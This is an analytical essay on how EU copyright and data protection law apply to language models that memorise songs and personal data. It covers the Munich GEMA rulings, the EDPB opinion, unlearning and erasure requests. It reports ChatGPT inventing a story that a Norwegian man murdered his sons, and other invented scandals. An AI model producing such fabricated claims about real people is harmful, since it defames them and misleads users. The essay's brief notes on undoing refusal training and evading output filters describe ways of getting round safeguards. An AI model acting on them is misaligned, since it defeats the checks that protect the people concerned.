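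Even if it worked perfectly, an output filter or training a model to refuse requests for lyrics would satisfy the second ban but leave OpenAI in breach of the first. OpenAI told the court that it adjusts its models' weights after the main training to stop them producing unwanted content, but the court still found that the models contained the songs.

The court said OpenAI could comply by buying a licence or by training a new model, which OpenAI estimated would take six months. It refused OpenAI a transitional period because GEMA had sent its formal warning more than a year earlier, leaving enough time to train one. Retraining would help only if OpenAI first found every copy and quotation of the lyrics in its training data. A developer could largely do this with a text search for nine known texts, but covering GEMA's entire repertoire would take far more work, and a licence could then be cheaper.

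A third way would be to remove the lyrics from the existing weights. OpenAI told the court that "unlearning" particular content isn't possible with current research. This supported its argument that a ban would be disproportionate, and the company warned that it might have to close its service in Germany. But it also left retraining or a licence as the only remedies, and the court found neither too harsh.

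OpenAI might also try moving the models to servers outside Germany, since the court applied German law to protect the songs in Germany. Moving them would not address the answers shown to German users, and other EU countries must implement the same reproduction right.

The appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It was still undecided when a German music magazine published *KI-Urteil* (2026) on 31 July 2026. OpenAI had told the first court that an appeal hearing was about 18 months away, which would mean spring 2027. GEMA may enforce each ban before then if it puts up €200,000 as security.

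### Songs in a music generator, and images in Stable Diffusion

The same court ruled on a second GEMA case in July 2026. LG München I (2026) ordered the American company Suno, whose service generates songs from short descriptions, to stop storing six pieces of music in its models' weights on German territory. They include "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The ruling isn't final. It extends the court's earlier reasoning from lyrics to music, and is stricter in that it also bans Suno from copying the six pieces in the United States to train a model. Suno had argued that American law allows this as fair use.

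The evidence was less clear than in the first case. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the complete original lyrics along with the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", and the model generated the tune. They did this 338 times, including 176 times for "Atemlos", and submitted the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. Suno objected that the lyrics largely dictate the rhythm and the melodic line. GEMA replied that they determine only which syllables are stressed. The court still banned the outputs, so the company can evidently remain responsible even when a user types in quite a lot.

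Suno argued that nobody could reconstruct an original recording exactly, because its software cuts recordings into slices of 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately discards detail. It also argued that its weights don't have room for even 1% of the training data. MP3 files also discard detail, so the first objection would apply to them too. The second is about the average across the training data, so it doesn't rule out a model memorising particular works, such as six famous songs or Harry Potter.

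Suno also pointed to filters that stop users from entering protected lyrics. GEMA replied that Suno had introduced them only after the lawsuit began, and that they stop the model from outputting memorised music but don't remove that music from the model. The order fits GEMA's view because it bans storage in the weights separately from the outputs.

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) presents the German and British decisions as opposites and adds that American courts haven't yet faced the question. The decisions conflict less than this suggests, because the High Court proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion's weights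 did not store Getty's images, whereas the Munich court found as a fact that the lyrics were in OpenAI's models. A judge could accept both decisions and hold that a model is a copy only of the works it has memorised. British rulings also don't bind courts in the EU.

### The Court of Justice may leave the question open

Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "reproduction" means for all member states. GEMA asked the Munich court to refer the case there, but it refused. The Munich court considered the law clear and was confident that the Court of Justice would address the core of the problem in *Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian court had already referred. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, also expected the Hungarian case to provide an answer.

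That now looks doubtful. Like Company, a press publisher, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot summarises its news articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser on the case, published his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. Szpunar (2026) considers the questions about training inadmissible because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He thinks the dispute is really about retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a web page and bases its answer on it. Retrieved text needn't be in the model's weights.

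He discusses training anyway, and warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He thinks that training on works involves reproducing them, but that the TDM exception generally covers this. He also thinks the three-step test is no obstacle. This international rule limits copyright exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. He would hold a chatbot's provider liable for infringing answers if it lacks credible and effective measures to prevent them.

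OpenAI will no doubt cite the opinion in its appeal. But the Munich court also accepted that the exception applies to AI training as such. The opinion and the Munich judgment conflict only if the exception extends to works that remain in the finished model, and Szpunar treats the trained model as a separate topic from the stages of training. A liability rule based on preventive measures would suit AI companies better than the Munich approach, since a good filter could satisfy it, but it concerns a model's answers, not its weights. Opinions of this kind don't bind the Court, which usually gives judgment some months later. If the Court agrees that the training questions are hypothetical, it can decide the case without addressing memorisation, and the appeal court in Munich will have to rule without guidance or refer its own questions to the Court.

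### Whether unlearning could end the infringement

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to apply a different test from the Munich court's. Under this functional approach, a model contains a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward to extract that work in outputs". They don't much like this result as policy, but consider it the most likely one under current law. Lemley is a law professor and Cooper a computer scientist, and both worked on the measurements of memorised books. Lemley has previously represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases.

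Both tests lead to the same result for the nine German songs, because asking for a song by its title is a very simple way to extract its lyrics. The results differ for texts that a model has memorised but hardly ever produces, such as much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B. Under the functional test, the model probably contains no copy of those passages. It may contain one under the Munich court's broader formulation, which requires only that someone with full access to the weights could perceive the work.

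The functional test is practical because it ties liability to something that can hurt an author's sales, and a claimant can prove it by prompting the model. But it also makes a model's status as a copy depend on the skill of whoever tries to extract the text. A work could count as absent from a model in March and present in June because a researcher had published a better prompt, even though no weight had changed. The Munich approach avoids this problem, but it makes a company liable for copies that might never reach a reader.

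How thorough unlearning would have to be depends on which test applies. Under the functional test, making the lyrics hard to extract would be enough. A method that only suppresses them might do, at least until someone found a way around it, which could happen quickly with an open-weight model.

Under the Munich ruling, unlearning could also end the infringement in the weights, since the ban concerns lyrics that are in the model and can be reproduced from it. But making the lyrics unlikely to appear would not be enough, because they would have to be gone from the model. Suppose a developer makes a chorus so improbable that no ordinary user will ever see it, but a little further training on unrelated text brings it back. The lyrics can't have come from the unrelated text, so the weights must still have held them in some form. If a court accepts that lyrics are a copy even when only full access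 to the weights would reveal them, it would probably accept that these are too. The narrower formulation, about "statistically probable" sequences, would give the developer a reasonable defence.

Even if OpenAI removed the lyrics from its models completely, it would still owe damages for the earlier copies. The ban would also stay in force, because German courts presume that someone who has infringed once will do so again, and normally only a binding promise backed by a penalty removes that presumption.

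The Munich court's method of proof may matter more in practice than its definition of a copy. The court inferred that the weights contained the lyrics because the model produced them in response to simple questions. After even a superficial attempt at unlearning, the same questions would probably no longer produce the lyrics. GEMA would then need other evidence that the weights still contained them, and OpenAI doesn't let outsiders inspect its weights. OpenAI could therefore suppress the lyrics without removing them and remain in breach of the first ban, without GEMA being able to prove it.

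## The European Data Protection Board's opinion on personal data in models

GEMA had to prove that OpenAI's models contained its songs. Under the GDPR, more of the burden of proof falls on the company, because Article 5 requires a controller to be able to show that it complies. But the regulation applies to a finished model only if the model contains personal data, and in 2024 Europe's data protection authorities disagreed about whether language models do.

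In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on common interpretations of the GDPR, whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data, even if the developer trained it on such data. The Irish authority supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It also asked when a company's "legitimate interest" can justify training and running a model, and what follows if the training was unlawful. The Board answered in December, in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must examine each case. National authorities have to take "utmost account" of the opinion, but courts may disagree with it.

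### The test for an anonymous model

The Board says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to output that data. The weights look nothing like the original text, but the GDPR covers information in any encoding, including one that only a machine can read. Some models cannot be considered anonymous, whatever testing might show, because their purpose is to supply personal data. The Board's examples are a model trained on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with data from its training.

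Any other model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

1. Someone extracts training data about a person directly from the model, with little or no use of its normal interface. This includes extraction that succeeds only with some probability.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The EDPB requires both likelihoods to be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used. Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. How likely someone is to use a given means depends on the cost and time involved, the technology available, what else the person searching knows, how the developer releases the model and how unusual the records in the training data are.

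The Board doesn't say what probability would be insignificant. Cooper and colleagues' threshold for books, a probability of 0.001, has no legal status here. The words "every person" make the test very strict for a general chatbot. Almost any such chatbot can give the date of birth of a well-known head of government, and a public fact about a living person is still personal data. Although the Board doesn't say so, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that the test, taken literally, rules out anonymity for practically every large general-purpose language model. Examining each case then makes a difference mainly for narrower models, such as one that sorts customers' emails by topic.

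The opinion is also inconsistent about the second condition. The Board asks in one paragraph whether users can obtain the training data, and in another whether any output relates to the people in that data. Suppose a chatbot falsely states that a real man named in its training data went to prison. The statement isn't training data, so it counts against the model only under the second wording. The Board also writes that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically, which favours the second, wider wording.

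### One model, downloaded and behind an interface

Access to the model affects the result. Suppose, for example, that a model has memorised a private individual's home address from several copies of an old club newsletter. When asked where she lives, it gives the right address 2% of the time and each of many wrong addresses at most 0.1% of the time.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and ask the model the question 1,000 times. The right address will appear about 20 times and a typical wrong one once or not at all, so the right one is easy to identify. This takes little time on rented hardware, and nobody else sees it happen. Someone with a list of addresses in her town can skip generating answers and read off the probability the model gives each address. The model therefore fails both conditions. A filter on the company's own service wouldn't help, and if the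 developer had trained the model to refuse such questions, a user could undo that with further training.

Now suppose the company keeps the weights on its own servers and offers only a chat window. A filter blocks 99.9% of answers that contain a private person's address, and the company suspends accounts that keep asking for one. Even a user who managed to ask 1,000 times would see the right address only 0.02 times on average (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.001). If the right address got through, the user couldn't tell it from a wrong one. The model could therefore meet the second condition, provided the filter also withstands rewordings, translations and other known tricks.

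The first condition is harder to meet because the weights are the same in both cases. The EDPB requires authorities to consider direct access to the model too, and notes that measures on outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. For example, the company's own engineers could switch off the filter and ask the 1,000 questions.

The company could respond that the Board accepts that an authority may reach a different result for an internal model that only employees can use than for a public one, because fewer people can try fewer methods. It could show that only a handful of engineers have access to the weights, that its rules forbid them to search for individuals and that its security makes theft unlikely. This argument would be quite good if finding the address took months of computing, but it is weak if finding it takes 1,000 short questions, since the test expressly includes the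 means available to the controller. Offering the model only through an interface protects the woman much better than offering it for download would, but the GDPR probably still applies to this model.

### The evidence a developer must keep

A company that calls its model anonymous has to back this up with documents. The EDPB wants authorities to look at how the company chose its sources, which personal data it filtered out before training, and whether it used techniques that limit memorisation. One of these is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can have much influence on the weights. The file should ideally also contain:

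- the measures taken for each source of training data, including web addresses
- any assessment of the risks to individuals, and the advice of the company's data protection officer
- the ratio of training data to weights, since a model with few weights and a lot of data has less room to memorise
- reports on attempts to extract data, stating who made them, when, how and with what results
- the information about remaining risks that the company gave to businesses using the model.

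The Board says that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The measurements on books support this. The ratio of training data to model weights is also weak evidence on its own, because it describes an average, while the Board's test for anonymity applies to every individual.

An authority may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance if it can't confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures. It doesn't have to extract anyone's address from the model first, so it avoids the problem of proof that GEMA would face if OpenAI merely suppressed the songs.

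### When training was unlawful

A company needs a legal basis to train on personal data. For text from the web, the basis is usually legitimate interest, because the company cannot ask everyone for consent. The EDPB accepts legitimate interest if the company pursues a lawful and clearly stated aim, has no less intrusive way of achieving it, and does not override the interests of the people concerned.

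Suppression has some legal value in that last step. The Board lists output filters, and further training that tries to "remove or suppress" personal data, among the measures that can tip the balance in a company's favour. A company can also replace names with invented ones before training, wait between collecting data and using them so that people have time to object, and honour erasure requests even where none of the legal grounds in Article 17 applies. It can invite people to report memorised data, along with the prompt that produced them, and then try unlearning. These measures count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. A filter can therefore help make the processing lawful without making the model anonymous.

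If a company had no valid legal basis for training on personal data, the consequences depend on what is still in the model and who uses it. If the same company runs a model that still holds the data, the unlawful training counts against it when it relies on legitimate interest again, and an order to delete the data would also prevent their later use. If another company deploys the model, it must check how the developer obtained the data. For example, a bank that builds a service on another company's model can't ignore a published ruling that the training was illegal. The required thoroughness of the check depends on the risk to the people whose data were used.

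The third possibility is that the developer trains the model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous. The GDPR then doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach doesn't make later use unlawful, although an authority can still act against the training itself. This gives companies a reason to invest in effective unlearning, but the standard is high because the likelihood of recovering personal data must be insignificant for everyone in the training set. Removing one woman's address may satisfy her request, but it doesn't change the model's legal status if the model still holds other people's addresses.

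Authorities can impose fines, temporarily restrict processing or order a company to erase the part of a dataset that it used unlawfully. If partial erasure is impossible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. They can order the erasure of personal data even if nobody has asked for it. Any such measure must be proportionate, and the factors the EDPB names include the risk to individuals, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and technical and financial feasibility. An authority may also consider whether the company could retrain the model instead.

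On these criteria, a small model trained entirely on stolen medical records would be an obvious candidate for erasure. A general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, whose training data included some unlawfully collected pages, would more likely lead to a fine and an order about specific data. Erasing the dataset alone would not help people whose details are already in the weights. If the model is open-weight, the developer also can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell recipients about an erasure, but a developer often doesn't know who they are.

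### The dispute over whether models store personal data

In July 2024, five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It said that training turns text into abstract mathematical representations, and that the model learns only how tokens relate to each other. The authority concluded that people have no right to have anything in the model itself erased or corrected, though they can still make such requests about a chatbot's inputs and outputs. On this view, a company could answer an erasure request with an effective filter, without changing the model. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing models to statistical reports, which contain only aggregated results.

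In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue that memorisation brings the model itself under the GDPR. They argue that the format of stored information is legally irrelevant, and compare models to JPEG and MP3 files, as the Munich court did for copyright. Unlike a statistical report, a model can answer a question about a named person. The answer may be partly wrong and still identify the person, as a blurred photograph can.

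Their last argument rests on an experiment with GPT-J, an older open-weight model with six billion weights. They used an editing method called MEMIT to change the surname of the American president encoded in the weights. The model completed a sentence about the president's surname with "Trump" before the edit and "Macron" after it. The researchers conclude that personal data are stored in models and can be edited. But the edited model still answered "Trump" when they worded the question differently. One fact about a very famous man doesn't show much about private individuals, but the result suggests that editing a fact for one prompt is far from erasing it.

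Hamburg's description of training is mostly right, but its conclusion doesn't follow. A single token doesn't identify anyone, just as a single letter in a text file doesn't, but tokens in a particular order can. A model that has memorised an address gives a very high probability to one such order. The comparison with statistical reports holds only for the many texts that a model has not memorised. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from OpenAI about song lyrics.

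Treating the whole model as personal data has awkward consequences, though. Storing, sharing or downloading the model would count as processing, and each act would need a legal basis. Nolte and colleagues apply this to individual researchers too, who could face fines of up to €20 million for serious breaches. They rightly say that practical difficulties don't make a law inapplicable. But the GDPR protects information about people, and it is more natural to treat a model as containing such information, as a hard disk might contain a few letters, than to treat every weight as data about everyone. An erasure request then concerns what the model holds about one person. Nolte and colleagues also suggest that some providers may be able to filter outputs instead of removing specific data, which would bring the practical results of their view closer to Hamburg's.

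France's authority, CNIL, takes a position between the two. In its 2025 guidance, it agrees with the Board that the GDPR will often apply to models trained on personal data, because such models can memorise that data, and it expects developers to test for this by trying to extract it. But CNIL treats the system built around a model separately. If robust filters make it very unlikely that users can obtain personal data, use of the system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model inside it does not. For erasure requests, CNIL prefers retraining but accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate. In the example of the woman's address, the GDPR might not cover a business customer's use of the system if the customer sees only the chat window, but the developer that holds the weights would remain responsible for them.

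The Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* also helps such customers more than developers. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that coded data remain personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not necessarily for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people they relate to.

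The judgment hardly changes the Board's test. It is about linking a code to a name, whereas memorised text about a person usually includes the name, so anyone who extracts the text knows whom it concerns. It is less certain that anyone can extract it, and the Board already asks which means people are reasonably likely to use to do so. The judgment could matter more to a developer that trains on coded hospital records without having the key. If the developer then published the weights, it would have to consider that some people who download them might be able to identify the patients.

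### Sensitive data and the Digital Omnibus

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data (sensitive data) unless an exception applies. The Board did not analyse this prohibition in its opinion, but recalled a strict ruling from 2023. Under that ruling, if a company collects a mixed dataset in bulk and can't separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the prohibition, unless an exception covers it. Almost any large collection of web pages contains such an item. In later guidelines on web scraping, summarised by Europrivacy, the Board suggests that a more lenient judgment about search engines, *GC and Others*, may be relevant where a company collects sensitive data only incidentally.

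The Digital Omnibus would add an explicit exception for sensitive data left in a model. Under the Commission's text, which the Council of European Dentists quotes in CED (2026), a controller that identifies sensitive data "shall remove such data". If removal would take disproportionate effort, the controller could instead suppress the data by keeping it out of outputs and away from third parties.

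The duty to remove applies only to data that the controller "identifies", so a company that never tests its model for memorised diagnoses might never have to remove any. The fallback, keeping the data from third parties, offers little to developers of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights is a third party and receives any data they contain. A developer that knows of sensitive data in its model could keep it from third parties by offering the model through a monitored interface, but not if it also published the weights.

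The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the exception would let sensitive data stay in AI systems wherever removal is considered disproportionate. However, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, welcomed the aim of an exception for sensitive data that remains incidentally. In the EDPB's February 2026 press release, *Digital Omnibus*, they asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a model's life.

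The authorities firmly opposed another part of the package, a new definition of personal data. According to the draft wording that noyb (2025) analysed, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if someone else can. The authorities said that this went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The member states' governments also rejected the new definition, but their position of October 2026 restores part of it in a separate article. According to KIberblick, coded data would not count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people concerned, but passing the data to someone who can would again count as processing personal data.

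*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position. Germany's reported objections were largely about other matters, such as cookie banners and trade secrets. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet begun in early December 2026, so the exception for leftover sensitive data was still a proposal. For now, the GDPR does not explicitly permit a company that finds a patient's diagnosis in its model to hide the diagnosis instead of removing it.

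## The Holmen complaint: asking OpenAI to erase false statements about a person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held a public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his three sons and tried to kill the third. He has never faced a criminal charge. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, which applies the GDPR although Norway isn't in the EU. No authority has ruled on the complaint yet.

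OpenAI's models had stored GEMA's songs more or less correctly, but the story about Holmen was new and false. The Holmen dispute concerns the GDPR's duties to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase it when it is wrong.

### What ChatGPT invented and what it got right

In the complaint, noyb (2025) quotes ChatGPT's whole answer. According to the answer, two boys aged 7 and 10 were found dead in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020, and their father was sentenced to 21 years in prison for a crime that shocked the nation. Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons. According to noyb, the age gap between the boys in the story is also close to the real one.

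The true details make the story more harmful, because an acquaintance who knows that Holmen has three boys has a reason to believe the rest. They also make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the answer was about another man with the same name. But they don't prove that the model had memorised anything about him. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model making up a story about a Norwegian could pick it by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the three sons, but with hundreds of millions of users, some invented biographies will happen to match.

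Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply that didn't address his case. OpenAI said publicly that it had since updated the version of ChatGPT concerned (DLN News, 2025). ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirms that it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. According to DLN News, a couple of further searches for his name still produced false statements, though none about killing anyone.

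noyb wants Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, until it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine. Deleting the output is easy, since the conversation is a record on OpenAI's servers. Fine-tuning is much harder, because nobody has shown that the weights contain a sentence about Holmen that further training could remove.

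### The earlier complaint about a date of birth

noyb had filed its first complaint about ChatGPT's false statements in Austria in April 2024, for an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT giving the wrong date, and OpenAI had told him that this was impossible. It could only block data on certain prompts. He also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data had led to the false date or where they came from.

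A date of birth is a simpler case than an invented murder because it has one correct value. But to have it corrected, Schrems might have to give OpenAI the true date, which would let the company process more of his data than before. Blocking would also work badly for Schrems because he is a well-known campaigner, and a filter triggered by his name would hide everything ChatGPT could correctly tell people about him.

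The Austrian authority tried to settle the matter. In June 2024 OpenAI answered Schrems's request for access to his data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. That September the authority decided that the case was cross-border, and by January 2025 the case had reached a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In October 2026 noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the case as pending.

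### What the accuracy principle requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. In Holmen's case, noyb accuses OpenAI of breaching only this provision. Relying on it alone helps noyb because the principle binds OpenAI even if no one has made a request, and noyb doesn't have to show that a ground for erasure applies.

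The drawback is that the word "reasonable" lets OpenAI argue that web search, together with a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes, is all that current technology allows. noyb objects that a company can't escape a legal duty by announcing that it doesn't comply. That is right about the warning, which doesn't make ChatGPT's answers more accurate. OpenAI's argument about the limits of technology is stronger, at least for errors that nobody has reported. But once Holmen had complained, checking what ChatGPT produced about him was a modest task.

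OpenAI might also deny that an invented story is personal data. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) argues that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. On that test, a crime novel written at a user's request with Holmen as the villain might fall outside the GDPR, but the answer he received would fall within it because it read like an encyclopaedia entry and gave his full name.

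### An erasure request step by step

Someone without a lawyer who writes to a company would normally rely on Article 16, the right to correction, or Article 17, the right to erasure. Holmen could use Article 17 to ask OpenAI to erase everything its model holds about him.

OpenAI must first find Holmen's data. It can verify his identity, but no reliable method exists for working out what the model has stored about him. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, a survey of how these rights work in machine learning, stress that the company has to examine the model itself, because the training files can't show what it has stored. The most mature technique is to plant random made-up details, called canaries, in the training data and test later whether the model leaks them. Only a developer who controls the training can do this, and it measures how much a model leaks in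 general, which doesn't help one person.

The GDPR doesn't require a controller to gather extra information just to identify someone, and Article 12(2) lets it refuse a request if it can show that it cannot identify the person. France's data protection authority, CNIL, accepts that developers generally can't identify a particular person within a model today. Grasshoff and colleagues call this argument reasonable under current law but warn that companies could use it as a loophole. The argument shouldn't work against Holmen for ChatGPT's answers, because Article 11 lets people supply the information that identifies them, and he has the exact question and the answer with his name in it.

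At least one of the six grounds in Article 17(1) must also apply. According to the Italian data protection authority's decision against OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), the company relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for training. That choice of legal basis affects two of the grounds.

| Ground for erasure | Does it fit Holmen's case? |
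|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose | Arguably, since a false story never served one |
| The person withdraws consent | No, because OpenAI doesn't rely on consent |
| The person objects, and the controller has no overriding grounds | Yes, probably |
| The processing is unlawful | Yes, if the inaccuracy breaches Article 5 |
| Another law requires erasure | Possibly, for example after a defamation ruling |
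| An online service collected the data from a child | No |

Holmen's objection is probably his best ground for erasure. Under Article 21, a company that relies on legitimate interest must show compelling reasons to continue after someone objects, and it is hard to think of a compelling reason to tell people that an innocent man killed his children.

OpenAI could then try to rely on the exceptions in Article 17(3), which cover freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Freedom of information protects a lot of what ChatGPT might tell people about Schrems, but it is a weak reason to keep a wrong birthday and no reason to keep an invented murder. The research exception applies only where erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and a commercial chatbot does not obviously qualify.

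Technical difficulty is not on the list, so excusing OpenAI because of cost requires more general ideas, such as proportionality or the freedom to conduct a business. CNIL relies on such ideas when it says that a company may in principle reject a request because retraining is so expensive. Juliussen and colleagues, quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, reach the opposite conclusion. They reason that full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee, so Article 17 entitles people to it. This reading is closer to the wording of the article, but taken literally it would let one person make a company rebuild a model that took months to train. A court would very likely look for a position between these two.

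Under Article 12, OpenAI must tell Holmen within a month what it has done, or why it needs a two-month extension. If it refuses his request, it must give reasons and tell him that he can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court. A template reply sent on time could still breach these rules.

Finally, Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient of the data about the correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In Holmen's case, the recipients would be any other users who had asked about him and seen the story. To find them, OpenAI could search its stored chats for his name, though this would mean going through other people's conversations.

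The problem grows when a company gives others copies of the model. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three situations. If OpenAI only runs the model as a service, it needs to update one copy. If a developer has supplied the model to business customers, it must try to inform them. CNIL also expects it to send them the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. If the developer has published the weights, Article 17(2) requires reasonable steps to inform other controllers, but people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times by March 2025. The GDPR has no equivalent of Article 17(2) for corrections.

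Many people who download a model also adapt it and pass it on. Grasshoff and colleagues call these adapted models "models in the dark", because the person whose data they contain usually doesn't know they exist, and the original developer may not either. Sending an update to the first recipients doesn't change a model that someone built from three others and renamed. Holmen's complaint doesn't raise this problem, because it concerns a model that OpenAI runs itself.

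### Why deletion may not stop the false story

Even if OpenAI removed every page that mentions Holmen from its training data and retrained the model, the new model would still learn from thousands of news reports what Norwegian court cases look like. It would also learn that the answer to "Who is…?" followed by a full name is usually a short biography of someone notable. When asked about Holmen, it could combine these patterns and again falsely state that he committed a crime.

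Unlearning has the same gap because it is defined as matching a model retrained without the data. If a model retrained without any page about Holmen called him a murderer in one answer out of 500, a perfectly unlearned model would do the same, and would breach the accuracy principle despite meeting the definition.

Adding information has drawbacks too. A developer could train the model on the sentence "Arve Hjalmar Holmen has never killed anyone", but that would teach it to associate his name with killing. The developer could instead train it on his real biography, but a private person may not want that in the model. And as the experiment by Nolte and colleagues showed, an edit may work for only one wording of a question.

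A more promising approach is to train the model to respond "I don't know" when asked about someone who appears rarely or never in its training data. This would also protect people who have never asked ChatGPT about themselves, because it changes the model's responses to all such names, but it doesn't remove anything about Holmen in particular.

noyb suggests in *AI hallucinations* that the incorrect data may remain in the system, and that only retraining could make certain they were gone. This would be a good argument if the model had learned the story from a false web page. If ChatGPT made it up when Holmen asked, there was nothing to leave behind except the conversation. The conversation does matter, however, because ChatGPT by default feeds users' chats into later training. An invention could in that way become training text, and a later model could memorise it.

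### Forms, blocked names and web search

Companies mostly handle such requests without changing the model's weights. In April 2023 OpenAI told the Italian authority that it had introduced a form through which Europeans could object to the use of their data or ask for erasure. It was still researching how to handle corrections, which people could request through the same form or by email. Its privacy policies of that period warned that it might be unable to correct a false statement. People could then ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output, but the policies did not promise to remove it from the model.

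In late November 2024 users discovered one way OpenAI did this. ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI told journalists that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon lifted the block. But several other names triggered the same error. One was Brian Hood, an Australian politician whom ChatGPT had falsely described as going to prison for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a sexual harassment scandal. A third was Guido Scorza, one of the four members of the Italian authority who had decided the case against OpenAI that same month.

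Blocking a name is quick and, unlike deletion, stops invented statements as well as memorised text. But it also hides true statements about the person and affects everyone with the same name. While the block on "David Mayer" lasted, a teacher of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to draft a letter with his own signature. Whether such a block can ever count as erasure in law is a separate dispute.

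Companies also commonly let people opt out of future training. OpenAI lets users exclude their chats, and in 2025 Meta gave Europeans a form to object before it trained on their public posts. Neither option changes a model that has already been trained, and Meta's form didn't cover what other people had posted about the person. For someone in Holmen's position, opting out is useful mainly because it keeps the false story in their chat out of the training data.

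Web search has probably helped Holmen most, because a chatbot is less likely to invent facts when it can draw on web pages. This works well for people with accurate pages about them, but much less well for someone with no web presence, like Holmen before he complained. A search for his name now mostly finds news reports about the complaint, all of which repeat the accusation in order to deny it. Search does not change the model's weights, so the old answer could return if someone used the same model without search.

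### What is missing from methods that change the model

In 2025, the European Data Protection Board published a study it had commissioned on how developers could correct and erase data in the model itself. The study, Shrishak's *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, treats correction as erasure followed by training on the right data. It dates from March 2024 and doesn't represent the Board's official position.

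Shrishak considers retraining effective but very expensive for large models. It also requires that someone still holds the training data and knows where each item came from, and many developers may not have those records. Approximate unlearning is cheaper, but Shrishak finds that it lacks strong guarantees and that the usual tests are unreliable. In one test, a researcher tries to tell from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training data. If the researcher does no better than chance, the record counts as deleted. But such guesses also tend to fail on a well-built model that was trained on the record, so a developer could pass the test without deleting anything.

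An authority also couldn't tell from the weights alone whether someone's data had contributed to them, because research cited by Shrishak shows that two models can end up with similar weights after training on entirely different data. Shrishak considers methods that only limit personal data in the output to be even less mature than unlearning, and easy to get around.

Two years later, Grasshoff and colleagues still found no standard way to verify that unlearning had worked. They add that a model can deteriorate sharply as developers remove more data, which gives companies a reason to resist requests. Unlearning can also expose the person who asked for it, because someone who queried the model before and after the change can compare the answers. In some experiments, attackers reconstructed the deleted data this way. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks faces this risk if anyone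 has kept a copy of an old version.

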